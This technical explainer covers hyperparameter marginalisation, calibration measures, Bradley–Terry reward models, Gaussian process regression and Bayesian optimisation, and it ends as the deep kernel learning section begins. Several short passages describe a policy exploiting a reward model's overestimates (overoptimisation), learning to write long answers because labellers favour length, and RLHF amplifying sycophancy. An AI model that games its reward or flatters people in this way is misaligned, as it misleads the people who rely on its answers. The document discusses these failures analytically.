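# Averaging over Hyperparameters and the Calibration of Learned Reward and Value Models

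## What is being averaged, and what calibration means

A reward model is trained to take a prompt and an answer and return one number, the reward, which is meant to track how much people would like the answer. Developers of language models use the reward to train a policy (the model that generates the answers) by reinforcement learning, or to pick the best of several answers. If a reward model scores one answer at 2.1 and another at 1.1, the one-point gap is a prediction about which answer a person would choose. That prediction depends on a finite set of labelled comparisons, one particular network, and settings chosen before training, so it is unclear how far to trust it.

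Those settings are hyperparameters, which determine the prior, the noise model or the training procedure. Statisticians have long been able to average over hyperparameters instead of choosing one value. In Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian method for fitting an unknown function to data, averaging often gives better error bars, but it does not correct a model whose basic form is wrong. Neither finding obviously applies to reward models, which are large networks trained by gradient descent and then used as the objective for a second round of optimisation. Checking whether they apply requires defining what is being averaged and what "better error bars" means.

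### Reward models, value models and the Bradley–Terry likelihood

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small linear layer that maps its final hidden state (the network's internal representation of the text) to a scalar. A value model can share that architecture, but it predicts the return, or chance of success, to expect from the current state under a given policy. Lambert notes that value models are trained by regression on samples from the current policy, whereas reward models are trained on comparisons between completed answers to the same prompt. A value model's target therefore changes whenever the policy changes.

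Most reward models turn comparisons into scores through the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a latent strength and sets the chance that a judge prefers item a to item b at a's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward r gives the form in common use:

P(a ≻ b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt and σ is the logistic function. A gap of zero means even odds, a gap of one means 73 percent, and a gap of two means 88 percent. To fit the network's weights w, one maximises the probability of the choices that labellers made, which is the same as minimising

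L(w) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(x, a⁺; w) − r(x, a⁻; w))

over n labelled pairs, with a⁺ the answer the labeller chose and a⁻ the one the labeller rejected.

This loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so adding an arbitrary constant, such as 100, to every score changes no prediction. The useful uncertainty is therefore about the gap. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, points out that this constant can inflate the spread between several trained networks' scores, even if the networks agree on every gap. It therefore adds a penalty that centres the scores around zero.

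Averaging also changes the prediction. If the gap is equally likely to be 0 or 4, plugging in the average gap of 2 gives a preference probability of 0.88, while averaging the two probabilities, 0.50 and 0.98, gives 0.74. The logistic curve flattens towards its ends, so uncertainty about the gap generally pulls the probability towards one half. A single fitted network leaves out this effect.

### Three levels of unknowns

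Behind a prediction of this kind lie unknown weights, unknown hyperparameters and an uncertain choice of model class. MacKay, in *Hyperparameters*, writes one application of Bayes' rule for each:

- Weights: p(w | D, θ, H) = p(D | w, θ, H) p(w | θ, H) / p(D | θ, H)
- Hyperparameters: p(θ | D, H) ∝ p(D | θ, H) p(θ | H)
- Model class: p(H | D) ∝ p(D | H) p(H)

D is the data, θ the hyperparameters and H the model class. The denominator in the line for the weights is the marginal likelihood, which MacKay calls the evidence. It is the probability of the data given the hyperparameters, with the weights integrated out. It reappears in the line for the hyperparameters, where it determines which values of θ are plausible.

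In a Gaussian process, the unknown function replaces the weights. The prior makes the function's values at any finite set of inputs jointly Gaussian, with a covariance that typically falls as the inputs move apart. θ includes the length-scale (how far apart two inputs must be before their function values become unrelated) and the noise variance. For a reward model, w is the network's weights, θ might be the precision of a prior on them, and H is the assumption that one scalar from this architecture, passed through the Bradley–Terry formula, generates the labels.

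### Fixing the hyperparameters or integrating them out

Type-II maximum likelihood (ML-II), also known as empirical Bayes, sets the hyperparameters to the single value θ̂ that maximises p(y | θ), where y stands for the observed targets. The prediction for the function's value f∗ at a new input is then

p(f∗ | y, θ̂)

Hyperparameter marginalisation keeps every value of θ and weights each by its posterior probability:

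p(f∗ | y) = ∫ p(f∗ | y, θ) p(θ | y) dθ, with p(θ | y) ∝ p(y | θ) p(θ)

Lalchand and Rasmussen (2019), in *Approximate Inference for Fully Bayesian Gaussian Process Regression*, describe how to average predictions over θ. With θ fixed and Gaussian noise, the prediction is a Gaussian whose mean and variance have closed forms. The posterior over θ has no closed form, so they draw samples of θ from an approximation to it and average the resulting predictions, which gives a mixture of Gaussians. Sampling takes a lot of computation because each evaluation of the marginal likelihood requires inverting a matrix with as many rows as there are training points. ML-II requires the same computation per evaluation but far fewer evaluations. Williams, in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, notes that the marginal likelihood is differentiable in θ, so gradient ascent can replace a grid search. Bayesian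 model averaging also averages predictions, but over model classes, weighting each class by p(H | D).

The difference between the two predictions shows up in the law of total variance:

Var(f∗ | y) = E[ Var(f∗ | y, θ) ] + Var[ E(f∗ | y, θ) ]

The outer expectation and the outer variance are both taken over p(θ | y). The first term, the expectation of the variance, averages the error bars from different settings of θ. The second term, the variance of the expectation, measures how much the central prediction varies across those settings. ML-II drops the second term and replaces the first with the error bar at θ̂. According to Dustin and Clarke (2024), in *A Conservation Law for Posterior Predictive Variance*, the second term vanishes if the posterior concentrates on a single value or if all the values with positive weight give the same prediction.

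Marginalising can narrow the error bars at some inputs. Suppose only two settings are possible, with posterior weights 0.6 and 0.4 under a flat prior, so ML-II selects the first. At some input the first setting has variance 4 and the second has variance 1, so the weighted average is 2.8. If their means differ by 0.5, this difference adds 0.06, and the total variance of 2.86 is well below the 4 that ML-II gives. If the means differ by 3, the difference adds 2.16 and the total is 4.96. Lalchand and Rasmussen describe ML-II as underestimating predictive uncertainty, which is a fair summary of the general tendency but does not hold at every input.

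How much the missing term matters depends on how sharply the data determine θ. MacKay works this out for linear models with Gaussian noise and a single prior precision α. If γ is the number of weights that the data determine well, the posterior for log α has a standard deviation of about √(2/γ). When γ is large, this posterior is sharply peaked and fixing α makes almost no difference. He thinks γ as small as 3 is often large enough. However, fixing α makes the variance of a prediction g·w too small when g points along the fitted weight vector. His correction adds a first-order approximation of the disagreement term, which is the variance of log α times (g·w′)², where w′ is the derivative of the fitted weights with respect to log α.

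By this argument, averaging over the prior precision adds little when a model has many well-determined weights that share one precision. The argument gives much weaker grounds for skipping the averaging when a kernel has a separate length-scale for every input dimension, because the data may barely constrain some of them. It also assumes that the posterior over α has one peak and that the data are not "grossly at variance" with the model.

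MacKay also warns against integrating out the wrong quantity, since averaging over hyperparameters does not help if the approximation to the weights is then centred in the wrong place. He compares ML-II with a procedure that integrates out α and then fits a Gaussian around the single most probable weight vector. Four objects yield measurements of 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8, each with noise of standard deviation 1, and both methods estimate the true values at roughly ±2.8 and ±2.5. When four unmeasured objects are added, the ML-II estimates do not change, but the other procedure shrinks its estimates for the measured objects to 0.04 or less in magnitude, with error bars of 0.11. The extra dimensions create a very high peak in probability density near the origin, and the procedure fits its Gaussian there even though the peak contains very little of the probability mass.

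For a network, Dustin and Clarke's three-term version of the law of total variance is more useful. It splits the variance of a new label into the noise that would remain if the weights were known, the variance in predictions across weight vectors under a given θ, and the variance in predictions across values of θ. *RewardUQ* makes a related distinction for preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, all the irreducible randomness is in the labeller's choice, and any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic, meaning that more data of the right kind would reduce it. An ensemble of networks trained separately with the same hyperparameters captures at best the variance across weight vectors, and gives no information about how the predictions would change under another θ.

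### Settings that have no marginal likelihood

Prior precision and noise scale are parameters of a probability model, so changing them changes the probability of the data. The learning rate, stopping time and random seed appear in neither the likelihood nor the prior, and affect only which weights the optimiser reaches. The seed typically does this by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data. Without further assumptions, for instance that networks trained with different seeds are samples from some posterior, these quantities have no marginal likelihood, and the posterior probability of a learning rate of 0.0001 is undefined.

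Practitioners mostly choose hyperparameters by search or habit. For an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a language model, the ETH group tried 27 combinations of three learning rates and three values for each of two regularisation strengths. They discarded settings whose calibration error on validation data exceeded a threshold, ranked the rest by a score that combines accuracy and confidence, and kept the best one, so they did not average over hyperparameters. The ensemble does average over its 20 networks, but it weights them equally, however well each explains the data. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to stop training after a single pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.

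Weight decay is a borderline case. A squared penalty on the weights is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior, so its strength can be treated as the prior's precision. One method in *RewardUQ* makes this link explicit by putting a Gaussian prior of precision λ on the last layer. It then uses a Laplace approximation, which is a Gaussian centred at the mode of the posterior with its covariance taken from the curvature there. This provides an approximate marginal likelihood for λ, but *RewardUQ* chose λ by grid search, along with the learning rate.

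### Calibration depends on the inputs

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: among the cases with a forecast of 0.8, the event should happen 80 percent of the time. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) gives a formal version that names the distribution. A predictor f is perfectly calibrated with respect to a distribution 𝒟 of inputs x and outcomes y if

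E[y | f(x) = v] = v

for every value v that f produces on inputs from 𝒟. One can check this from predictions and outcomes alone, as *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) observes, without looking at the inputs. That is convenient, but it also means that errors on different inputs can cancel.

Suppose a reward model gives a probability of 0.8 on two kinds of comparison, and labellers agree with it 90 percent of the time on one kind and 70 percent on the other. On an even mix, the model is perfectly calibrated. If a policy trained against the reward then produces almost only comparisons of the 70 percent kind, the unchanged model is overconfident by ten percentage points. This shift can happen even if optimisation does not favour inputs that the model overrates, but training a policy to raise its score can push it towards them. If the policy drifts far enough, the learned score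 keeps rising while true quality falls, which is overoptimisation.

### How to measure it

**Negative log predictive density (NLPD)** is the average of −log p(y | x, D) over held-out points, and lower is better. If a Gaussian forecast has standard deviation 1 and the outcome lands 3 units from its mean, the loss is 5.4; with a standard deviation of 3, it is 2.5. When the outcome lands exactly on the mean, the narrow forecast does better, 0.9 against 2.0. For preferences, the Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs is the NLPD, and a forecast of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 if the labeller agrees and 2.30 if not. NLPD is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution. As *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains, such rules reward calibration and sharpness (how concentrated the forecasts are) in a single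 number. Calibration can't be read off that number alone, because a lower NLPD can come from better central predictions with error bars that are no better calibrated.

**Interval coverage** is the share of held-out outcomes that fall inside their stated intervals. If 164 of 200 test values lie within their 95 percent intervals, coverage is 82 percent and the intervals are too narrow. *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (2021) requires stated and observed frequencies to match at every quantile, not just at one level. The marginalised Gaussian process predicts a mixture of Gaussians, which has no formula for its quantiles. Lalchand and Rasmussen therefore draw samples from the mixture at each test input, sort them, and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

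**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts predicted probabilities into bins, takes the absolute difference between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the cases. If 60 of 100 forecasts are 0.9 and come true 80 percent of the time, and the other 40 are 0.6 and come true 60 percent of the time, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The weights depend on the input distribution, as *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) notes. If the share of 0.9 forecasts fell from 60 percent to 10 percent, the ECE would drop to 0.01 with no change in the model.

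Preference datasets store each pair as chosen and rejected, so if the chosen answer always comes first, the first answer is preferred 100 percent of the time in every bin. *RewardUQ* therefore includes each pair in both orders, with opposite labels. It also adds an analogous calibration error for upper and lower bounds on the probability.

None of this guarantees that a calibrated model is any use. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) gives the standard example: on a balanced problem with two classes, a classifier that always reports a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. The reward-model equivalent is one that gives every answer the same score. It predicts 0.5 for every pair, and once each pair appears in both orders its ECE is zero on any dataset whatever. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) shows what is missing by splitting the mean squared error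 of a probability forecast:

MSE = Var(Y) − Var(E[Y | f(X)]) + E[(f(X) − E[Y | f(X)])²]

The subtracted term is sharpness, here meaning the variation in outcomes that the forecast accounts for, and the last term is miscalibration. For the constant forecast, both terms are zero and the error is 0.25. A calibrated forecaster that gives 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half has a sharpness of 0.16 and an error of 0.09. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence of good forecasts, and it should be reported with a measure of accuracy or an NLPD.

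### When the model is wrong

All the posteriors above assume that some setting of the model matches the process that produced the data. If none does, the model is misspecified, and averaging over θ combines models that are all wrong, possibly in the same way. With enough data, the posterior typically concentrates on the least wrong of them, so the disagreement terms shrink and the error bars narrow around a wrong answer.

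A reward model can be misspecified because its model class cannot fit how people label. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single number, so it cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers, a to d. Labellers prefer b to d 98 percent of the time, d to c 94 percent and c to b 64 percent. Under Bradley–Terry the log-odds around such a cycle must sum to zero, but here they sum to about 7.3. Measured by average log-odds, the true preferences favour the pair a and b over the pair c and d. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward gives a and b the lower average score, even with unlimited data, and changing the prior precision cannot correct this reversal.

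The example is artificial, and real labels may rarely be this misleading. Still, *Lecture 8*, on the website of Lambert's book, gives reasons to expect milder problems: preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, can be circular when the choice is complex, and have several dimensions that a scalar reward reduces to one. Work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour instead of comparisons, gives some idea of how much such errors matter. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that all the standard models of how behaviour follows from preferences are too simple, and ask how much error each one tolerates. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of the human can produce a large error in the reward. In its experiments,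 though, the reward error fell consistently as the model of the human improved, so the worst case does not seem typical.

The labels may also fail to express what anyone wanted, in which case a reward model can fit them perfectly and still be wrong. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference data as a proxy signal, which developers use because they cannot write the real objective as a loss function. Suppose labellers pick the longer of two answers 70 percent of the time, whether or not it is accurate. A reward model that predicts exactly this has the right model class for the labels and is perfectly calibrated, and more comparisons from the same labellers will not reveal the error. A policy trained on it will learn to write long answers. Marginalisation can't correct this because it relies on the likelihood of the labels.

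A claim that averaging has improved a model's uncertainty therefore raises three questions, for a small regression as much as for the reward model behind a chatbot:

1. What did the method average over, and with what weights? Posterior weights on θ, equal weights on random seeds and a grid search with one winner are easy to confuse under the word "Bayesian".
2. Could the model class represent the process that produced the data? With reward models this has to cover both how people label and whether the labels express what the developers want.
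3. Did anyone check calibration on inputs that an optimiser had chosen, or only on held-out data that resemble the training set?

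## Gaussian processes with a handful of hyperparameters

Gaussian process regression is the case most favourable to averaging over hyperparameters. The marginal likelihood has an exact formula, most models have between three and a few dozen hyperparameters, and datasets are often too small to determine all of them.

A Gaussian process prior needs a kernel, or covariance function, which gives the covariance between the function's values at any two inputs. The most common one is the squared exponential:

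k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

The signal variance σ_f² controls how far the function strays from its mean, and ℓ is the length-scale. With the noise variance, there are three hyperparameters. A model with several inputs can use one length-scale for all of them or give each input its own. Using separate length-scales is called automatic relevance determination (ARD), because a very long length-scale effectively removes an input from the model. Modellers can also add and multiply kernels, for instance to combine a slow trend with a yearly cycle, and each component brings more hyperparameters.

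Let C be the covariance matrix of the N training targets y, noise included, and let k∗ hold the covariances between a new input x∗ and the training inputs. With a prior mean of zero, the prediction for the function's value at x∗ is Gaussian, with

mean = k∗ᵀ C⁻¹ y

variance = k(x∗, x∗) − k∗ᵀ C⁻¹ k∗

With the hyperparameters θ fixed, the training targets affect a Gaussian process's predictive mean but not its variance. The error bars depend only on where the training inputs lie, so surprising observations can widen them only by changing θ. A bad estimate of θ therefore directly distorts the error bars.

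### Why a single best setting can mislead

ML-II looks for the θ that maximises

log p(y | θ) = −½ yᵀ C⁻¹ y − ½ log |C| − (N/2) log 2π

The first term rewards fit. The second penalises flexible kernels, which could have produced many other datasets equally well. This penalty limits overfitting, but very different hyperparameters can still score well. For example, a few scattered points may come from a fast-changing function with little noise or from a smooth function with a lot of noise. Svensson, Dahlin and Schön (2015), in *Marginalizing Gaussian Process Hyperparameters Using Sequential Monte Carlo*, give an example with nine points in which the posterior for θ has two modes. The modes imply visibly different curves, and the curve that ML-II returns depends on where the optimiser starts.

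Flat ridges cause a different problem, because a gradient-based optimiser can stall on them. De Ath, Everson and Fieldsend (2021), in *How Bayesian Should Bayesian Optimisation Be?*, drew data from a Gaussian process with known hyperparameters and ran a gradient-based optimiser from nine starting points. Only two runs ended near the maximum, and three got stuck on a plateau where the gradient was almost zero. More data do not always remove a ridge. Lalchand, Burt and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Gaussian Process Hyperparameters*, give the example of Brownian motion, where doubling both the signal variance and the length-scale leaves the distribution of the function unchanged. Observations can therefore determine the ratio of the two but neither value separately. The same is true of some widely used kernels, however densely one samples a fixed interval.

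When there are many input dimensions and few training points, the marginal likelihood is exactly flat along some directions in the space of length-scales. *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (Tang, Muthyala and Paulson, 2026) shows this for kernels that depend on a weighted distance between points, Σ (x_k − x′_k)² / ℓ_k². Ten training points form 45 pairs. With more than 45 input dimensions, some combined change to the length-scales leaves all 45 distances the same, and so leaves the marginal likelihood the same. Predictions at new points generally do change. A prior on the length-scales will favour some of these settings over others, but Tang and colleagues point out that this preference contains no information from the data.

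Some of ML-II's failures are failures of the optimiser, and averaging is not the only way to fix them. In *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization*, Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026) search over hyperparameters on a log scale from 16 starting points and keep the best result. On one engineering benchmark, the default settings of a popular software library often learned only the mean of the data, and the more careful search avoided this while maximising the same kind of objective. Restarts help to find the highest peak, but not when the data support several settings about equally well, because even a perfect optimiser returns only one.

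### What averaging does to one prediction

Suppose two settings remain plausible, with posterior weights 0.7 and 0.3. At some input the first predicts a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second predicts a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 1. The averaged mean is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3, and the two terms of the law of total variance are:

- within settings: 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.475
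- between settings: 0.7 × (1 − 1.3)² + 0.3 × (2 − 1.3)² = 0.21

The total variance is 0.685, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for the better-fitting setting alone. That setting's 95 percent interval runs from 0.02 to 1.98. If the mixture is the right distribution, this interval contains the true value only about 80 percent of the time. The mixture's central 95 percent interval runs from 0.02 to 3.38, so nearly all the extra width is on the upper side, where the less likely setting places most of its probability.

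### Sampling the hyperparameters

Real problems have a continuum of settings. Three methods of approximating the posterior over them recur in the studies below.

**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC)** treats the negative log posterior as a landscape and the current θ as a ball on its surface. In each round, the sampler gives the ball a random push, follows its path in small steps using the gradient, and proposes the end point as the next sample. An acceptance test corrects for numerical error in the path, so in the long run the sampler visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Every small step requires inverting C again. Most of the studies here use the No-U-Turn Sampler, a version of HMC that chooses the path length automatically. They usually run several chains, since a ball in one valley may rarely cross to another. Lalchand and Rasmussen ran four chains, then used one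 of them for predictions.

**Variational inference** replaces sampling with optimisation. It searches a family of simple distributions for the member closest to the posterior, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Lalchand and Rasmussen use Gaussians over the logarithms of the hyperparameters. Their mean-field version treats the hyperparameters as independent and needs 22 numbers to describe 11 of them. The full-rank version also fits their correlations and needs 77. A mean-field Gaussian cannot fit a diagonal ridge in the posterior, and neither version can represent two separate modes.

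**Nested sampling** starts from the prior. Simpson, Lalchand and Rasmussen (2020), in *Marginalised Gaussian Processes with Nested Sampling*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw a set of "live" points, typically 100, from the prior over θ.
2. Move the point with the lowest marginal likelihood to a list of saved points.
3. Replace it with a new draw from the prior whose marginal likelihood is higher than that of the point just removed.
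4. Repeat until the live points account for less than 1 percent of the estimated total.

With 100 live points, each round shrinks the remaining prior mass by about 1 percent, so roughly 37 percent is left after 100 rounds. Each saved point is weighted by its marginal likelihood times the prior mass removed in its round. Normalising these weights gives the posterior weights. Their sum before normalising estimates the probability of the data under the kernel, averaged over the hyperparameter prior, and can be used to compare kernels. The live points can occupy several modes at once, and the method needs no gradients. *Nested Slice Sampling* (2026) adapts the method to graphics processors and applies it to the same problem.

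### Results on regression data

Lalchand and Rasmussen compared ML-II with HMC and both variational schemes on four datasets. The last four columns give the NLPD on held-out data (lower is better).

| Dataset | Points | Hyperparameters | ML-II | HMC | Mean-field | Full-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CO2 | 732 | 11 | 3.03 | 2.53 | 2.05 | 1.99 |
| Airline | 144 | 6 | 4.62 | 4.31 | 4.36 | 4.34 |
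| Concrete | 1,030 | 10 | 3.19 | 3.06 | 3.07 | 3.17 |
| Wine | 1,599 | 13 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The two large gains are on time series, where the test requires extrapolating beyond the training period. On Wine, which Lalchand and Rasmussen describe as nearly linear, averaging over 13 hyperparameters changes little. The number of hyperparameters is therefore a poor guide to how much averaging will help.

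A rough calculation suggests that much of the gain is in accuracy, not calibration. If a Gaussian forecast uses one standard deviation throughout, equal to its root mean squared error (RMSE), its NLPD is 1.42 plus the natural logarithm of the RMSE. On Airline, HMC cut the RMSE from 21.08 to 16.47, which by this formula would lower the NLPD by 0.25, compared with an observed fall of 0.31. On CO2, the RMSE fell from 4.23 to 2.37, which would lower the NLPD by 0.58, more than the observed fall of 0.50. Lalchand and Rasmussen conclude that ML-II had settled in an inferior local optimum on Airline, so a better optimiser might have achieved part of the same gain. The HMC result on Airline also depends on ML-II, because Lalchand and Rasmussen centred the priors on the ML-II estimates. Those priors had to be narrow because the data determined several hyperparameters so weakly.

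In the CO2 row, HMC is the most faithful of the three approximations and has the lowest RMSE, yet both variational schemes clearly beat it on NLPD, so the difference must lie in the error bars. HMC produced a wider spread of functions than the variational schemes, and the likeliest explanation is that its intervals were too wide for this test period. The better NLPD does not make the variational schemes better approximations to the posterior. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, show that a less accurate approximation can have a higher test log-likelihood. They fit a regression with constant noise to 100 points whose noise varies, then deliberately inflate the variance of an accurate approximate posterior. The score on test data improves, but the 95 percent interval for the slope goes from 0.63–1.07 under the exact posterior to −0.29–1.99,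 which no longer rules out a slope of zero. On CO2 the narrower approximations scored better instead, but it is still true that the exact posterior need not predict best if the model is wrong. The CO2 result may also be partly luck, since the test set is the last 187 points of a single record and errors along one extrapolation tend to be correlated.

Simpson and colleagues tested the spectral mixture kernel, which is particularly hard for ML-II. It describes a function by its frequencies, and each component has a weight, a central frequency and a bandwidth. Many frequencies can fit the same few points, so the marginal likelihood has many peaks. They drew four functions from a two-component kernel and generated training sets of 10, 30 and 100 points at three noise levels. Nested sampling had a lower average NLPD than ML-II in all nine settings, although ML-II had five random restarts. With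 ten points, ML-II drastically underestimated the noise. HMC did about as well as nested sampling with ten points but worse with 100, perhaps because it explored only one mode. The model class contained the true functions, so this is close to a best case for averaging.

On 13 real time series, using a kernel with seven components and 22 hyperparameters, the mean NLPD was 18.7 for ML-II, 6.3 for HMC and 6.0 for nested sampling. Most of that gap comes from one series, on wages, where ML-II scored 159, so a large part of the benefit of averaging is protection against occasional very poor predictions. Without that series, the means are about 7.0 for ML-II and 5.9 for nested sampling, and ML-II beats nested sampling on two of the remaining 12. With a squared exponential kernel, all three methods were within 0.02 of each other on four of the 13 series.

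Simpson and colleagues also report interval coverage, a more direct check of calibration, on a series of daily births. The 95 percent intervals contained 84 percent of the test points under ML-II, 93 percent under HMC and 99 percent under nested sampling. HMC's coverage was closest to 95 percent, but its NLPD on this series (5.23) was slightly worse than ML-II's (5.17).

Averaging over hyperparameters helps less on larger datasets. Exact Gaussian processes become slow to compute beyond a few thousand points, so practitioners use sparse versions that summarise the data through a smaller set of inducing points. Lalchand and colleagues sampled the hyperparameters with HMC and optimised the positions of 100 inducing points. On a one-dimensional example with a gap in the data, the NLPD fell from 0.214 to 0.065 and the RMSE from 0.580 to 0.537. On five standard datasets of 308 to 1,599 points,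 the RMSE fell each time, but never by more than about one standard error. On Boston, for example, it fell from 3.291 to 3.286, and on Yacht from 0.412 to 0.387. Replacing the sparse approximation with an exact Gaussian process helped more than averaging did on four of the five datasets, though on the largest, sampling from the exact model took 1,426 seconds, against 61 for the sparse one.

Svensson and colleagues found no significant difference on data from a robot arm, with 23 hyperparameters and between 256 and 2,048 training points. Their sampler used only 15 samples of θ and took about as long as the optimiser. This kind of result is what one would expect from MacKay's argument about well-determined parameters. It also fits the summary in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), according to which averaging over θ should give better-calibrated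 intervals mainly when there are few data or many inputs.

### Limits of marginal-likelihood weights

Weighting hyperparameter settings by their marginal likelihood assumes that settings which explain the training data well can also be trusted elsewhere. The evidence on this is mixed. *Uncertainty Quantification for Free Energy Calculations by Generalized Hierarchical Bayesian Inference* (2026) compared two ways of weighting hyperparameters when estimating free energy surfaces. With marginal likelihood weights, the stated uncertainty rose as data were added. Weights based on how well each setting predicted left-out observations gave uncertainties that followed the actual errors more closely. However, in regression tests by Johnson and colleagues, using leave-one-out prediction to choose a single setting did badly with few data, usually producing intervals that were too narrow.

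*Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (Pion and Vazquez, 2025) reviews a 2021 theoretical result by Hadji and Szabó on squared exponential kernels whose length-scale is set by maximum marginal likelihood. For a large class of true functions, the coverage of the resulting credible sets tends to zero as data accumulate. Averaging over the length-scale may not help much if its posterior also concentrates. Pion and Vazquez instead keep the Gaussian process's central prediction and refit the error distribution to leave-one-out residuals. On a standard test function with 150 training points, this improved calibration without loss of accuracy. Their definition of calibration requires test inputs to come from the same distribution as the training inputs, a condition that fails once an algorithm starts choosing its own inputs.

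### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation searches for the best input to a function that takes a lot of time or resources to evaluate, such as the performance of a robot under different controller settings. It fits a Gaussian process, here called the surrogate, to the evaluations made so far. An acquisition function then scores every candidate input using the surrogate's mean and variance. The algorithm evaluates the real function at the highest-scoring candidate, adds the result to the data and refits the surrogate.

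Two acquisition functions are common. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best value so far, counting a worse value as zero. The upper confidence bound is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. To take account of uncertain hyperparameters, one computes the acquisition function α under each of M sampled settings and averages:

α(x) ≈ (1/M) Σ α(x | θ_m)

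In the two-setting example, suppose higher values are better and the best so far is 2. Under the better-fitting setting alone, the expected improvement is about 0.004, so the search would probably ignore this input. Averaging over both settings raises the expected improvement to about 0.12 and the upper confidence bound, with a multiplier of 2, from 2.0 to 2.6. Averaging encourages exploration here, which helps only if the search was exploring too little.

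De Ath and colleagues tested this on 15 benchmark functions with 2 to 10 inputs, without noise and at three noise levels. They allowed 200 evaluations per run and repeated each run 51 times. They compared HMC and the two variational schemes with a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which maximises the marginal likelihood times a prior. MAP is a stronger baseline than ML-II because even a weak prior discourages extreme hyperparameter values. They measured regret, the gap between the best value found and the true optimum.

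- With expected improvement and one length-scale per input, HMC was almost always better than MAP.
- With expected improvement and a shared length-scale, neither was consistently better.
- With the upper confidence bound, HMC was almost always worse.

De Ath and colleagues attribute the poor results with the upper confidence bound to over-exploration. The multiplier in their version grows with the number of evaluations, so the rule already explores a great deal, and averaging moved consecutive evaluations even further apart. Expected improvement tends to explore too little, so it had more to gain from averaging. Without noise, expected improvement with separate length-scales and HMC did best, and the differences between methods shrank as noise increased. The variational schemes mostly did worse than MAP, probably because a Gaussian fits a curved ridge badly. Better estimates of uncertainty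 about the function do not always improve the search, because the result depends on how the acquisition function uses them.

Saikai (2022), in *The case for fully Bayesian optimisation in small-sample trials*, tested much smaller budgets. He ran 101 searches on the two-input Ackley function, a standard test with many local minima. Each search used expected improvement and made up to 30 evaluations after a single random starting point. Median regret was about the same for ML-II and for averaging with HMC, but the bad runs differed. As evaluations accumulated, the 90th percentile of regret kept falling with averaging but stayed high with ML-II. Averaging took about ten times as much computation, which is trivial if each evaluation is a real experiment.

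This agrees with the wages series, where averaging mainly prevented a severe failure. But the averaged version had informative priors on all three hyperparameters, and Saikai didn't include a MAP baseline, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from averaging and how much from the priors. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) recommends starting with MAP estimation, because mild priors keep the hyperparameters in a sensible range with little downside. The initial hyperparameter values also matter. In *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025), maximum likelihood with a fixed initial length-scale did no better than random search on two simulated robot-control problems.

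Another option is to use fewer uncertain hyperparameters. Tang and colleagues replaced the separate length-scales with a single shared one, fitted by MAP, and left the rest of the search unchanged. This often improved the results, even when the true length-scales differed between inputs, although separate length-scales did better when the differences were strong enough. When the data barely constrain dozens of length-scales, a slightly wrong model with one well-determined length-scale can be more useful than the correct model.

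De Ath and colleagues and Saikai measured regret, which doesn't show whether the surrogate was calibrated at the inputs the search selected. A search can reach low regret with a poorly calibrated surrogate because each step brings a true evaluation at the chosen point. Suppose the surrogate predicts 3 at some input where the real value is 0. The search evaluates that input because of the error, and the refitted surrogate then predicts about 0 there and lower values nearby. The observation also shifts the posterior over the hyperparameters, perhaps towards a shorter length-scale and wider error bars elsewhere. The search therefore corrects an overestimate within an evaluation or two. Underestimates are harder to correct, since the search may never visit a region that the surrogate wrongly rates as poor, and Saikai notes that an unlucky starting point can mislead even the averaged version in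 this way. A policy trained against a fixed reward model receives no new true evaluations, so nothing corrects the reward model's overestimates either.

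## Deep kernel learning, where network weights become hyperparameters

Standard Gaussian process kernels compare raw inputs. This works for time series but not for photographs, because two pictures of the same face can differ in almost every pixel. Deep kernel learning passes the inputs through a neural network before the kernel compares them, so the model can learn which inputs are alike. Training fits the network's weights as hyperparameters, so the number of hyperparameters rises from a few dozen to thousands or millions. This is much closer to the scale of a reward model, and ML-II behaves differently at that scale.

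### How a deep kernel works

A network g with weights φ maps each input to a short vector of features, and an ordinary kernel compares the features:

k_deep(x, x′) = k(g(x; φ), g(x′; φ))

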